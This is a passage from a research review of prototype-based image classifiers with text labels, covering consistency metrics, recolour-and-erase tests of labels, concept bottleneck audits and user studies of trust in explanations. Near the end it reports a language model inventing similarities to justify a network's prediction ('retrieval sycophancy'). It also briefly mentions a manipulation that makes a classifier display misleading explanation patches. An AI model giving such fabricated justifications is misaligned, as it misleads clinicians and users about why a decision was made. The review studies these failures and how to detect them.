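Using only class labels, Huang and colleagues improved consistency far more than most descriptions could be expected to. They first changed ProtoPNet's similarity measure and training settings and added a loss that keeps the prototypes of a class different from each other. With a ResNet-34 backbone, these changes raised consistency from 15.1 to 52.9 per cent. Letting each prototype affect only its own class raised it to 67.5 per cent. Adding a loss that makes the late layers keep the spatial layout of the early ones then raised it to 70.6 per cent. Together, the changes raised accuracy from 79.2 to 84.0 per cent.

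A version of the original ProtoPNet with added text that reached a consistency of 50 per cent would therefore improve greatly on the baseline but still score below a text-free network from 2022.

Higher scores may also come from stronger image models. Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning*, trained several prototype networks on the text-free image model DINOv2. The table shows their CUB results with the same ViT-B backbone and five prototypes per class. Distinctiveness is 1 minus the average overlap between the boxes of a class's prototypes, so it is low when several prototypes highlight the same place.

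| Network on DINOv2 | Consistency (%) | Stability (%) | Distinctiveness (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 1.30 | 63.84 | 11.99 | 88.16 |
| ProtoPool | 29.27 | 57.49 | 89.62 | 89.90 |
| TesNet | 58.60 | 74.60 | 81.93 | 90.35 |
| Huang and colleagues | 67.80 | 74.40 | 72.12 | 90.06 |
| Zhu and colleagues | 66.40 | 82.97 | 94.45 | 90.82 |

The networks differ by less than three points in accuracy but by more than 66 points in consistency. DINOv2 makes all of them accurate without ensuring that each prototype stays on one part. Huang and colleagues found that consistency generally rises with accuracy, but ProtoPNet on DINOv2 is a clear exception. It is more accurate than with any of their convolutional backbones, yet almost none of its prototypes are consistent.

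The stability score also has a weakness, because a box that contains no keypoints with or without noise can count as stable. Such boxes probably account for some of ProtoPNet's 63.84 per cent stability, since its strongest activations are mostly outside the bird in the examples that Zhu and colleagues show.

Zhu and colleagues obtain their prototypes by sorting patches into groups instead of adjusting them through the classification loss. For each species, the software discards the background patches and divides the rest roughly equally among five prototypes. Each prototype then moves towards the average of its patches. A second stage keeps the prototypes fixed and trains a few added layers to separate the species.

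After the first stage alone, with DINOv2 unchanged, consistency was already 63.74 per cent and accuracy was 77.96 per cent. Consistency was 28.40 per cent without the step that discards background patches, and 4.09 per cent without the rules for assigning patches. High consistency therefore depends on good features and a suitable way of grouping them, and does not require descriptions.

The result for background patches matters especially for text guidance, because a map for the word "bird" also identifies which patches to ignore. Any method that separates the bird from the background may therefore provide some of the benefit that papers credit to descriptions.

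Distinctiveness is worth reporting alongside consistency because five prototypes that all activate on the bird's head can each be perfectly consistent, and five different captions would make them look like five pieces of evidence. Prototypes scattered over the background would also be distinct, so Zhu and colleagues add a comprehensiveness score that compares the combined area of the prototypes with the outline of the bird.

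Other recent systems that don't use text look for whole regions. *Beyond Patches* (Alehdaghi, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) introduces PCMNet, which needs only class labels. It finds larger connected regions, such as a car's grille, and groups the features of each region into concepts. Its class score also includes features from outside the discovered parts, so a list of its part concepts does not fully explain a prediction.

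*Exploring Interpretability for Visual Prompt Tuning with Cross-Layer Concepts* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces IVPT, which adds region-based prototypes to several layers of a frozen image model and shares them between classes. Information from different regions can mix in later layers, so IVPT's highlighted regions need the same misalignment test as ProtoPNet's. YoursProtoP instead lets users split prototypes.

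A fixed-size box works poorly for PCMNet and IVPT, because no single peak can represent a prototype that covers a whole wing. Model builders have a wider choice in the 22 metrics collected by Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, but they should choose before seeing the results.

### Isolating the effect of the text

Measuring what the descriptions contribute requires training the same system four times and changing only the text. The backbone, its starting weights, the number of prototypes, the other losses, the cropping and the heat-map method all have to stay the same. The scores in this table are invented.

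| Text used in training | Consistency (%) | What the run contains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | Images, class labels and the other losses |
| Class name only | 70 | A map or vector for "cardinal", without any part or colour |
| Shuffled descriptions | 69 | Real phrases about the wrong species |
| Correct descriptions | 71 | Real phrases about the right species |

Consistency rises by 9 points from the first row to the last, but the class name alone gives 8 of those points, perhaps because its map covers the bird and keeps prototypes off the background. The correct descriptions add one point to that and score two points higher than the shuffled ones. A paper that compared only the first and last rows could attribute all 9 points to the descriptions. The results were similar when CLIP was used as a classifier, where random words did about as well as real descriptions once the class name was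 present.

A difference of one or two points may only reflect variation between training runs. If the score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs and the builder trains each version four times, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 1.5 × √(2/4), or about 1.1 points, so a one-point lead could easily be due to chance. Counting the network's 2,000 prototypes as separate observations would make the result look far more certain than it is, because they all come from the same training run.

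The builder should also tune the same number of settings for every row, using separate validation images. Carmichael and colleagues found that ProtoPNet's published code used test accuracy to influence training, and that none of the ProtoPNet extensions for image classification they discuss had a validation set in its code. If a text-guided system is tuned on test accuracy more than its baseline is, it can gain a point or two without any help from the text.

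The consistency score misses the effect of some ways of shuffling descriptions. Suppose the builder swaps "red crown" and "white belly" between two prototypes before training, and the text-conditioned maps work well. The prototype meant for the crown then learns the belly, and vice versa. Each still stays on one part, so the consistency score doesn't change. The text would seem to have had no effect, even though it determined which part each prototype learned.

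This control therefore needs the share for the named part. If the text determines where the prototypes activate, the box of the first prototype should contain the belly, the part named in its training phrase, instead of the crown. If the box still contains the crown, the images and class labels determined the location.

A stricter test of the wording swaps only the colours, so that the cardinal's prototype trains with "yellow crown". The prototype should activate in the same location even if the system interprets the phrase perfectly, so no keypoint score can show whether the word "yellow" had an effect.

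### Text controls in published systems

GRAPE comes closest to a proper control among the prototype systems. It includes runs without the alignment loss and a comparison of text anchors with random vectors, though that comparison was inconclusive. It has no run with the finding's name alone.

The Locality-aware model has no run with shuffled phrases, and PRISM's abstract doesn't mention a text control. A test of SPANet would have to shuffle its concept labels as well as the words.

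Studies of classifiers without part prototypes have better controls. GALS learned a different task when its description named scenery instead of a bird. PEEB's accuracy fell sharply when Pham and colleagues gave it descriptions of the wrong species, but they swapped the text after training. Their result shows that the trained classifier depends on its descriptions, but not whether PEEB would have learned equally well from the wrong ones, which the run with shuffled descriptions tests.

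## Testing whether a prototype responds to what its words describe

A prototype that activates on the crown in every photograph passes the consistency test, but it may respond to the crown's outline and ignore its colour. Map alignment does not prevent this, because it trains only the location of a prototype's activation. Testing whether "red" belongs in the label requires changing the crown's colour and checking whether the prototype's score changes.

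### Five edits to a photograph

Nauta, Jutte and colleagues ran such a test on ProtoPNet in 2020, in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*. They trained a network with 2,000 prototypes on cropped CUB photographs, where it reached 78.3 per cent accuracy, and made five altered copies of each image:

- The low-contrast copy blends every pixel with the image's average grey.
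- The low-saturation copy blends the image with its own greyscale version.
- The hue copy shifts all the colours, so that a blue bird becomes purple.
- The shape copy bends the image along horizontal and vertical waves.
- The texture copy passes through a noise filter that smooths fine plumage but keeps the bird's outline.

The five edits were tuned until each moved the network's features by the same average distance, because a harsher edit would make the property it changes look more important. They were also kept mild, because a network can behave erratically on images unlike its training images. The hue edit shifts colours by at most a tenth of the colour circle, which can turn red into orange or pink but not into green.

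The importance of a property for one prototype and one image is

local importance = g − ĝ

where g is the prototype's similarity to the original image and ĝ is its similarity to the edited copy at the same position. The global importance is the average of these differences over all training images, weighted by g. The weights matter because a prototype for a crown barely reacts to any edit of a photograph that shows no crown. Suppose the hue edit lowers the similarity from 3.0 to 2.4 in one image, while a second image without a crown stays at 0.5. The plain average is 0.30, but the weighted one is 0.6 × 3.0 / 3.5 ≈ 0.51.

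Contrast and saturation had a small effect on most prototypes. Shape, texture and especially hue had a large effect on some and little effect on others, even when the prototypes looked alike to a person. Of four similar-looking prototypes of the white pelican, one relied mostly on shape and contrast, two on hue and one on texture.

Some prototypes responded to different features than their pictures suggest. One shows webbed feet, but hue mattered most and shape very little, and the photographs of other species that matched it best showed red feet. Another seems to show a red eye, but it also matched black-eyed birds, and Nauta and colleagues concluded that it represents dark and light stripes around the eye. A captioning model given only these two pictures would probably write "webbed feet" and "red eye", which would misdescribe what the network responds to.

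A fixed caption that is right on average can also be wrong for a particular photograph. For example, one prototype depended mainly on shape overall, but some test images matched it because of their hue, texture or contrast.

Each edit in the procedure changes the whole photograph, which makes it hard to test whether a prototype responds to what its words describe. If the hue edit lowers the score of a crown prototype, the cause may be the crown or the leaves behind it, because a patch vector can depend on distant pixels. Testing "red crown" requires editing the crown and the background separately.

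### A test for "red crown"

Testing a prototype labelled "red crown" requires test photographs in which the crown is visible and the prototype activates on it. The test compares the prototype's average activation on the originals with its activation on three edited versions. In this invented example, four prototypes all average 0.80 on the originals.

| Crown recoloured | Crown erased | Background recoloured | Label that fits |
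|---|---|---|---|
| 0.74 | 0.35 | 0.78 | "crown" |
| 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.78 | "red crown" |
| 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.42 | The colour of the background |
| 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.79 | None yet; another part or property must be tested |

Erasing the crown reduces the first prototype's response by 0.45, while changing the crown's colour reduces it by only 0.06. The prototype therefore depends on the crown but very little on its colour. The colour in the label is wrong as a description of what the prototype responds to, although every photograph in the set shows a red crown and a person would accept the label.

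A prototype rarely scores zero anywhere, so the 0.35 that remains after the crown is erased doesn't necessarily have a second cause. The prototype's average score on other parts of the same birds gives a baseline. If that baseline is 0.33, erasing the crown removed nearly all of the score above it.

The new crown colours should be ones that real birds have, such as brown or yellow, and the edit should keep the pattern of light and dark to preserve the feather texture. The background should get a colour change of the same size. An erased crown can be filled with the neighbouring plumage, and repeating the test with a blur instead shows whether the result depends on the filler.

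The same mean drop can come from very different results on individual photographs. If recolouring has no effect on nine photographs out of ten and causes a drop of 0.60 on the tenth, the mean drop is again 0.06. The builder should look at the drop for each photograph and at which photographs have large drops.

The reverse edit, painting a brown crown red, is also useful. If "red crown" is the right label, this edit should raise the activation, and painting the wing red should have little effect. If painting the wing red creates a new peak there, "red" alone describes the prototype better.

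### From the prototype to the decision

The last step is to measure how much each edit changes the class score. If the first prototype in the table has a class weight of 1.2, recolouring the crown lowers the prototype's contribution by 1.2 × 0.06 ≈ 0.07, and erasing the crown lowers it by 1.2 × 0.45 = 0.54.

The class score may change by a different amount, because other prototypes respond to the same edit. If recolouring lowers the cardinal's total score by 0.60, about 0.53 of that drop comes through prototypes with other labels, perhaps "pointed crest" or "black face". Redness then clearly matters to the decision, but the explanation attaches it to the wrong prototype.

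The builder should record the gap between the top two species' scores as well as the top score itself. If recolouring the crown lowers both scores by 0.60, the gap stays the same.

The network has to search the whole image again to compute the class score, since another patch may become the best match when the crown disappears. The label test should keep the position fixed, as Nauta and colleagues did, because a second red patch elsewhere on the bird could otherwise hide the effect of the edit.

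### Named scores that draw on other evidence

None of the studies described here reports this full test for a prototype system with text. More evidence exists on concept bottleneck models, whose units also have names, and most of it suggests that accurate scores often depend on information other than what those names describe.

Margeloiu and colleagues showed saliency maps in which "wing pattern" covered the entire bird and "leg color" missed the leg. These are single examples, and the researchers doubted that existing saliency methods suit concept models. Their other experiment does not need saliency maps. For each of ten concepts, they trained a model to grade arthritis in knee X-rays through that concept alone, and compared it with a predictor that received the concept's true value. The error was between 0.44 and 0.50 when the model learned the concept and the grade together, and between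 0.59 and 0.80 when the predictor used the true values. The concept units must therefore have carried information about the grade that the concept labels did not contain.

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) blacked out parts of CUB photographs and measured how much the concept scores changed, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the "tail colour" score depends on the tail, covering the tail should change it much more than covering another part.

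| Concept model | Change when the named part is covered | Change when an unrelated part is covered |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bottleneck | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Label-free bottleneck | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| Probabilistic bottleneck | 0.008 | 0.007 |

The two kinds of mask had almost the same effect in all four models. The label-free model learned its concepts with CLIP's help and the others learned theirs from human labels, so changing the source of the labels did not fix the problem. The ordinary bottleneck did better on photographs of everyday scenes, where the concepts are separate objects such as bowls and spoons (0.144 against 0.095).

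The result of such a test can depend on how the image is edited. Raman and colleagues also made images with a square or a triangle at each position, chosen independently, so that one shape gives no information about the others. Their seven-layer model recognised every shape. Covering a shape changed its own score by 0.500, while covering a different shape changed it by only 0.052, so each score appeared to depend mainly on its own part of the image. But an optimiser allowed to change any pixel outside the shape's area could move the score by 1.000, its full range. The covering test shows how the model responds to ordinary disturbances, but not how far an attacker could change its scores.

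Huang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*, used CUB's keypoints instead of masks. Much as in the consistency score, they centred a box, here 90 × 90 pixels, on the peak of each concept's map and counted how often the box contained the named part. Across eight backbones, the ordinary concept bottleneck model scored 11.7 to 26.2 per cent and the label-free one 12.0 to 32.3 per cent. In one photograph, removing the bird's head lowered the probability of "grey forehead" only from 86.4 to 82.7 per cent.

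The lowest of these scores may be poor evidence about the models. The box covers 16 per cent of a 224 × 224 pixel image, so a randomly placed box could score about as well. The ordinary bottleneck's three lowest scores also come from transformer backbones, and Huang and colleagues located its concepts with Grad-CAM++, a variant of a method designed for convolutional networks.

Their own model, which predicts concepts from part prototypes, scored 43.2 per cent with a ResNet-34 backbone, compared with 21.1 per cent for the ordinary bottleneck. Adding losses that keep the feature map aligned with the image, and that make concepts about the same body part peak in the same place, raised this to 70.5 per cent. Part of the gap may come from how the maps are produced, because the new model uses its own activation maps and the older ones depend on Grad-CAM++. Each concept's map also averages only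 the ten most important of 2,000 prototypes, so it can omit much of what determines the concept's score.

### The head as a stand-in for the bird

*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) is the newest study and the most useful for prototypes. In its concept model, each score comes from only one patch of 33 × 33 pixels, so the location of the evidence is certain. The model compares every patch with a learned vector for the concept and keeps the highest cosine similarity, as many prototype networks do.

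Even so, the model often used the wrong part. A peak counted as correct if it lay within 15 per cent of the bounding box's diagonal from the named part of the bird. With CUB's majority-vote labels, the peak was correct for 80 per cent of head concepts but only 18 per cent of body concepts. The head is the best clue to the species, so under these labels the model could predict "white belly" from the face. With the original labels for each photograph, accuracy was 59 per cent for head concepts and 46 per cent for body concepts, but it remained poor for tails (8 per cent) and legs (4 per cent).

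Blurring gave similar results. With the majority-vote labels, blurring the named part lowered a concept's score by 0.437 on average, on a scale from −1 to 1. Blurring an unrelated part of the bird lowered it by about 0.28, almost two thirds as much, while blurring a random area lowered it by only about 0.08. A comparison with random masks alone would therefore make the model look better grounded than it is. Blurring the head lowered the scores of head concepts by 0.755, while blurring the parts named by the other concepts lowered their scores by just 0.135.

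Saralajew and colleagues ran the same test on a concept embedding model, which stores a hidden vector for each concept as well as the score it displays. Blurring the named part changed the predicted species in 19.4 per cent of cases but lowered the displayed score by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a user watching the scores would have seen almost no change.

### Which of these findings apply to prototypes

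The finding about the head applies almost directly to prototype systems that train on species labels, or on one description per species, because this training also rewards the network for using the head for everything. A test of "white belly" should therefore erase the head as well as the belly. This check is even more important for an ordinary prototype network than for the model with small patches, because information about the face can reach the belly's patch vector without moving the peak of the activation map.

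The X-ray result has a parallel too, since a classification loss can likewise pull a prototype away from what its text anchor describes.

Concept embedding models reached 76.9 per cent accuracy on CUB, but a linear classifier given only their displayed scores reached 69.7 per cent, so some of the evidence bypassed the scores. This cannot happen in ProtoPNet, where all the evidence passes through the prototype scores. A system that added a second path from the image to the class would lose this guarantee. Huang and colleagues suspect that the older bottlenecks lose location information because they average all patches before scoring any concept, which prototype networks do not do.

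All of these concept studies test where in the image the evidence lies. None of them changes a part's colour while leaving the part in place, so even a perfect result would support the word "crown" in a description but not the word "red".

### Artificial birds with removable parts

Erasing a part from a real photograph is difficult because no one knows what the bird would look like without it. In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) avoided this problem by rendering artificial birds. Each of their 50 species combines one of 4 beaks, 3 pairs of eyes, 4 pairs of feet, 9 tails and 6 wings. They sampled the species at random from the 2,592 possible combinations, so knowing one part helps much less in predicting the others than it does in nature.

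Their software can render the same scene again without the beak. They also include birds with missing parts in the training set and count every species that has all the remaining parts as a correct answer. The network has therefore already seen birds without beaks when the test begins.

To check a ProtoPNet trained on these images, Hesse and colleagues compared 1,000 highlighted patches with the patches of the matching prototypes. Only 510 pairs shared a body part. Of the test patches, 26.3 per cent touched none of the five kinds of body part, and 18.5 per cent contained four or five parts. Patches with that many parts can easily share one with a prototype, but they cannot be given a specific label. Some of the patches without parts may result from errors in drawing the enlarged activation map.

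They also tested whether explanations correctly rank parts by their effect on the decision. They removed each part in turn, recorded the drop in the class score, and compared the ranking of these drops with the explanation's ranking. ProtoPNet did poorly on this test, which was a weak point for all the explanation methods they examined.

The birds have plain surfaces and are built from a small set of parts, so a network that passes this test could still fail on photographs. Removing a beak also removes both its colour and its shape. Rendering the same wing in a different colour would better test whether a prototype responds to what its words describe, but the published analysis of ProtoPNet did not do this.

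Prototypes can also match different parts in different images when the images are real photographs. In *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models*, Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues proposed that a prototype should show one distinct thing that a person can recognise, match it at any size or angle, and be relevant to the task. They assessed ProtoPNet and two related methods against these criteria. A prototype that showed the skis of a snowmobile also matched wheels, tracks and entire vehicles. Another, for the neck of the rusty blackbird, had its strongest match at the eyes, the beak or the neck, depending on the photograph. Five of the ten prototypes for the western grebe showed its neck.

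They also used a version of the game "Guess who?", in which players identify someone by asking about visible features, and concluded that the prototypes were still far from giving definite explanations. Their examples rely on inspecting images by eye, which is enough to cast doubt on the name "skis" but not to establish what the prototype responds to. The next step would be to erase the skis and the tracks separately and measure how the prototype's response changes.

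### Translating only what drives the decision

A naming method can be designed to pass such tests by describing only what affects the prediction. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2025) introduces TEXTER, which does this for ordinary classifiers. In the paper's example, a classifier recognises a cat on a sofa. An earlier method, which translates the features of the whole image into words, returns "cushions", while TEXTER returns "whisker spots".

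TEXTER first selects the six units in the network that contribute most to the predicted class. An optimiser then creates a synthetic picture that activates these units strongly. A linear map, trained on ImageNet photographs, projects the classifier's features for this picture into CLIP's vector space, where TEXTER picks the closest of about 130 descriptions. GPT-3.5 writes 100 of them from the class name, and a vision-language model writes the other 30 from the input photograph and the class name.

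Yamauchi and colleagues ran the classifier on the synthetic pictures to check that the pictures keep the relevant evidence. Accuracy was 92 per cent with a ResNet-50. With a vision transformer it was only 11 per cent, but it rose to 99 per cent when they first split the features into a larger set of units, only a few of which are active at once. The same step lowered accuracy from 79 to 48 per cent with a ResNet-50 trained without labels.

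These figures show that the pictures contain enough information to recognise the class, but not that the chosen words are right. All the candidate descriptions come from models that are given the predicted class, so for a cat the list will mostly contain typical cat features. If the classifier relied on a watermark, TEXTER would probably still return something about a cat. The final comparison also uses CLIP, which has trouble with colours and parts.

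A builder could adapt the idea to prototypes by creating a picture that activates a single prototype and looking for words that describe the picture. Those words would be a better guess than a caption of the training patch because they start from what activates the prototype, but they would still need the recolour-and-erase test.

A label based on a prototype's displayed patch can be wrong, because the patch can mislead even when the classifier works well. *Birds look like cars* describes a manipulation that makes a bird classifier explain its decisions with pieces of cars, though it is still right 85 per cent of the time. Editing the bird images would show what activates these prototypes, regardless of which patches are displayed.

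### Are edited images a fair test?

An image of a bird with a grey smear in place of its crown is unlike anything in the training set. If the prototype's score falls, the cause may be the missing crown or the unfamiliar smear. This is a serious objection to relying on any single edit, and researchers have answered it in different ways.

Nauta and colleagues made only mild edits, which can fail to reveal that a prototype depends on a property. For example, the score of a prototype that matches any color from pink to orange would barely change under their hue shift, although the prototype might not match a brown crown. Training on images with missing parts, as was done for the artificial birds, more fully addresses the problem that edited images differ from the training images. But it produces a different network, so it cannot be used to audit a classifier that is already in use.

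For an existing network, the best solution is a control that damages another part of the image in the same way. The damage itself should disrupt the network about as much when a smear of the same size is on the wing as when it is on the crown, so the difference between the two drops is due to the crown. The blurring results show why the control should cover another body part rather than a random area. It also helps to repeat the edit with another filler, as Raman and colleagues did when they confirmed their masking results with an average colour in place of black.

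Unedited photographs offer another check. Raman and colleagues compared pairs of real images that share the value of one concept but differ in others, and looked for the largest difference in that concept's score. For a prototype, one could compare red-crowned males with brown-crowned females of the same species. The sexes usually differ in more than the crown, so this comparison cannot replace the edit.

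### When two properties always occur together

If every bird with a red crown in the training set also has a pointed crest, the network has no reason to tell the two apart. Raman and colleagues proved a general version of this. Suppose that s other concepts each have a value that settles the concept in question with an error of at most α, and that each of these values occurs in at least a share β of the images. Then some predictor that uses only the other concepts has an error of at most

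α + (1 − β)^s

The second term is the chance that none of the s clues is present, calculated as if they occurred independently. With five clues, an error of 5 per cent and a share of 40 per cent, the bound is 0.05 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.13. A unit called "red crown" could therefore be right in at least 87 per cent of images without using the crown.

More varied training data reduces the problem. When Raman and colleagues trained on half of the available concept combinations instead of a quarter, a concept's scores varied less between images with the same label for that concept, for both birds and everyday scenes. Someone building a model for real species can't choose the combinations freely, but can add photographs of females, young birds and unusual plumages.

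Editing images can separate properties that always occur together in the data. If every pointed crest in the data is red, for example, an edit can make one brown. But one edit may change several properties. Nauta and colleagues acknowledge that their texture filter can also slightly affect shape. A prototype's response may also depend on a combination of two properties, so that changing one at a time gives the wrong answer. Here are three invented prototypes that all respond to a red, pointed crest.

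| What the prototype needs | Original | Recoloured | Reshaped | Both edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointed outline | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| Red colour and pointed outline | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| Red colour or pointed outline | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.40 |

In the last row, each edit alone barely changes the score, so a tester who made only single edits would wrongly conclude that the prototype uses neither property. The "red crown" prototype, whose score fell only from 0.80 to 0.74, could be a similar case, with the outline making up for the lost colour. Before deleting "red" from its label, the builder should recolour the crown and change its outline in the same image. If the score then falls much further than it does with the new outline alone, colour contributes to the score, and "red or pointed crown" would be the accurate label.

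## What people conclude from prototypes with words attached

Editing a photograph can show whether "red crown" is true of a prototype, but not what a person does after reading the phrase. They may trust the classifier more, catch more of its mistakes, or ignore the words and look at the bird. No published study appears to have tested whether labels on part prototypes help people or mislead them. The 120 participants in the recent user study by Pardyl and colleagues saw image patches without words. The closest evidence comes from studies of prototypes without labels and studies of written explanations and named concepts without prototypes.

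### Telling right predictions from wrong ones

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 studies with 50 people each, 950 in total, all recruited online. They compared ProtoPNet and ProtoTree with two heat-map methods, Grad-CAM and BagNet. They left species names off the bird photographs so that participants could not answer from what they already knew about a species. For ProtoPNet, they left out most technical details and focused the display on the pairs of matching patches.

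In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. With ProtoPNet, they believed 73.2 per cent of the correct predictions, but also 53.6 per cent of the wrong ones. With ProtoTree, the figures were 66.0 and 62.8 per cent, so its explanations barely helped participants spot mistakes.

In another task, participants saw four predictions for the same photograph, each with its explanation, and chose the one they thought was correct. Guessing would succeed 25 per cent of the time. Participants chose correctly in 54.5 per cent of cases with ProtoPNet, 33.8 per cent with ProtoTree and 71.2 per cent with Grad-CAM. These figures cover only photographs that the classifier had identified correctly. For photographs it had misidentified, accuracy with Grad-CAM fell to 26.4 per cent, and Kim and colleagues report no such figure for the prototype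 networks.

Participants also rated how similar the matched patches looked. For ProtoTree, their ratings had almost no correlation with the model's scores (0.06). For ProtoPNet, Kim and colleagues treated a negative rank correlation as agreement and found −0.25 in one study and −0.52 in another, neither statistically significant. The p-values (0.49 and 0.12) are those expected from ten data points, too few for even a correlation of −0.6 to be significant. The ProtoPNet result is therefore better read as inconclusive than as proof of a mismatch.

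People valued the explanations more than their performance justified. They wanted a model to be 6.2 points more accurate before they would give up explanations for low-risk uses, and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk ones. After learning their scores, they rated their understanding of the method lower, and several said they had expected to do better.

In a version with heat maps of everyday photographs, Kim and colleagues also showed people the true class name, and accuracy fell slightly. They suggest that the name led people to favour heat maps that covered the named object well, which was not the best clue to the right answer. A label such as "red crown" could similarly lead people to look for a red crown instead of comparing the patches.

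### Clear prototypes, poor matches

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, objected to aspects of this design because people use fine rating scales differently and the rectangles around patches can include parts of the bird when the activation is on the background. They instead outlined the activated area and asked online workers to choose between two examples or answer "both" or "none". The networks were trained on photographs of birds, cars, and cats and dogs, and the table gives results for four of the six.

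| Network | Prototype judged acceptable (%) | Prototype judged similar to the matched patch (%) | Model's decision guessed correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 65.50 | 40.41 | 96.01 |
| TesNet | 95.18 | 42.98 | 92.86 |
| ProtoTree | 89.56 | 34.97 | – |
| ProtoPool | 61.11 | 31.71 | 48.77 |

The middle column matters most for captions. Workers accepted nearly all of TesNet's prototypes as meaningful parts but found fewer than half of its matches similar. A caption written from a prototype's own picture could therefore describe that picture well but not fit most of the photographs matched to the prototype.

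Davoodi and colleagues explain that a network can classify an image correctly as long as a patch is closer to the right class's prototype than to the others, even if the patch and prototype look very different. They trained a TesNet on the cats and dogs with seven prototypes, one per class. It was about 88 per cent accurate, although its prototypes looked very little like the patches they matched.

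The high scores in the last column are less impressive than they seem. Davoodi and colleagues showed participants the ten most active prototypes, each with a relative confidence and a class number, and told them to look at those numbers. If seven of the ten prototypes have the number 14, participants can reasonably guess 14 without looking at any picture. The researchers also used only photographs for which the top ten prototypes were enough to reproduce the model's decision, which was true of just 12 per cent of ProtoPool's decisions. The 96 per cent for ProtoPNet shows that people can follow its tally, but not that they know what its prototypes detect.

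### Written explanations and wrong advice

The best evidence on adding text comes from medicine. In *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024), 85 doctors and medical students each judged 80 chest X-rays. For each image, a classifier suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and was right 70 per cent of the time. Each participant saw 20 images with no explanation, 20 with a Grad-CAM heat map, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both. They believed they were using four different systems, but the classifier was the same throughout.

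The text generator received the classifier's prediction along with the image features, so it wrote to support a conclusion already reached. Three radiologists rated how much of each explanation was medically correct. These ratings don't measure faithfulness, because a medically correct sentence about a lung can still misstate why the classifier suggested pneumonia.

The four conditions did not differ significantly when averaged over all images. When the advice was wrong, however, accuracy was 7.3 points lower with text alone than with text and a heat map, and 6.2 points lower than with a heat map alone. The most dangerous explanations contained much correct information but supported wrong advice. In that case, participants were 10.1 per cent more likely to agree with the classifier with the text than with no explanation.

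Text also helped when the advice was right but the explanation was poor. Accuracy was then 6.6 points higher with text than with heat maps, again because people agreed with the text anyway. Overall, they agreed with the advice 67.3 per cent of the time with text alone, compared with an average of 63.8 per cent with the other explanation types.

Combining text with a heat map raised accuracy by 6.3 points over no explanation when the quality of the explanation matched that of the advice, meaning that right advice came with a good explanation or wrong advice with a poor one. When the two did not match, the combination lowered accuracy by 3.9 points, although this drop narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). A doctor cannot tell in advance which case applies, so adding a heat map to the text is a partial remedy at best. Many of the study's differences only just pass the usual 5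 per cent threshold.

On average, participants ranked text first and heat maps last, and they estimated that the system with heat maps was 17 per cent less accurate than the one with text. Someone relying only on a survey of preferences would have recommended text alone and missed its drawback.

People respond similarly to written answers from chatbots. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when they saw links to sources or inconsistencies in the explanation. The nearest equivalent for a prototype labelled "red crown" would be to show a dozen of the image patches that match it most strongly, including those without a red crown, but nobody seems to have tested this.

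### Named concepts that people can change

Concept bottleneck models also show their users short phrases. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) tested such models with 705 people in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* In the first of two studies, participants classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent. They were right 76 per cent of the time without help, 81 per cent when they saw the model's answer, and 83 per cent when they also saw six concepts such as "time pressure". The last two figures do not differ significantly.

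The concepts made more difference on emails that the model got wrong. Participants who saw them were right in 68 per cent of these cases, compared with 55 per cent for those who saw only the model's answer (p = 0.047). This is some of the best evidence that named reasons can help people notice a mistake, although each person saw only two such emails. A third group could switch concepts on and off, and did so mainly where the model had detected a concept wrongly.

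The second study used two sparrow species from CUB and concepts such as "striped chest". From both studies, Bogani and colleagues conclude that concepts improve decisions only if the task feels difficult, the concepts are easy to recognise and people actively change them.

Many people who can adjust a model's concepts don't. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) had 12 people with expertise in dermatology judge skin images and 104 lay people play blackjack with a model's advice. All 12 experts and 52 of the players could adjust concepts, and seven of those experts and 23 of those players changed at least one. The explanations brought people's decisions closer to the model's but did not significantly improve their accuracy, and some of the added trust was misplaced.

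People notice when a concept contradicts what they see. In a study reported in *Clarity* (2026), participants rated concept models on a scale from −2 ("almost sure it's wrong") to 2 ("almost sure it's right"). Models with specially trained concept predictors averaged 0.789, and models that took their concepts from a vision-language model averaged −0.033. People can easily catch a wrong label such as "striped chest" when the chest in the photograph is plain. It is harder for them to notice that "red crown" is the wrong label for a prototype that responds to the crown's outline, because the crown in the picture is red.

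### Reasons invented to fit a prediction

A language model that writes the explanation can make this worse. In *ProtoMedAgent*, Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and colleagues (2026) worked with a prototype network that sorts patients into normal bone density, osteopenia (low density) and osteoporosis. It uses spine scans and clinical data from 4,160 patients. They report that a language model asked to explain the network's matches tends to invent similarities that justify the prediction, which they call "retrieval sycophancy".

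Their remedy is to settle what the report may claim before the language model writes it:

1. A vision-language model describes each prototype's scan several times under different prompts. The software keeps the statements that agree and stores them, with the clinical data, on a "ProtoCard".
2. A new patient's scan gets a similar list of statements.
3. Ordinary code compares the lists and sorts the statements into those that are shared, those found only in the patient and those found only in the prototype. If the lists disagree too much, the system leaves out comparisons based on the image.
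4. One language model writes the report from these sets. Another checks it for unsupported claims and sends it back for correction.

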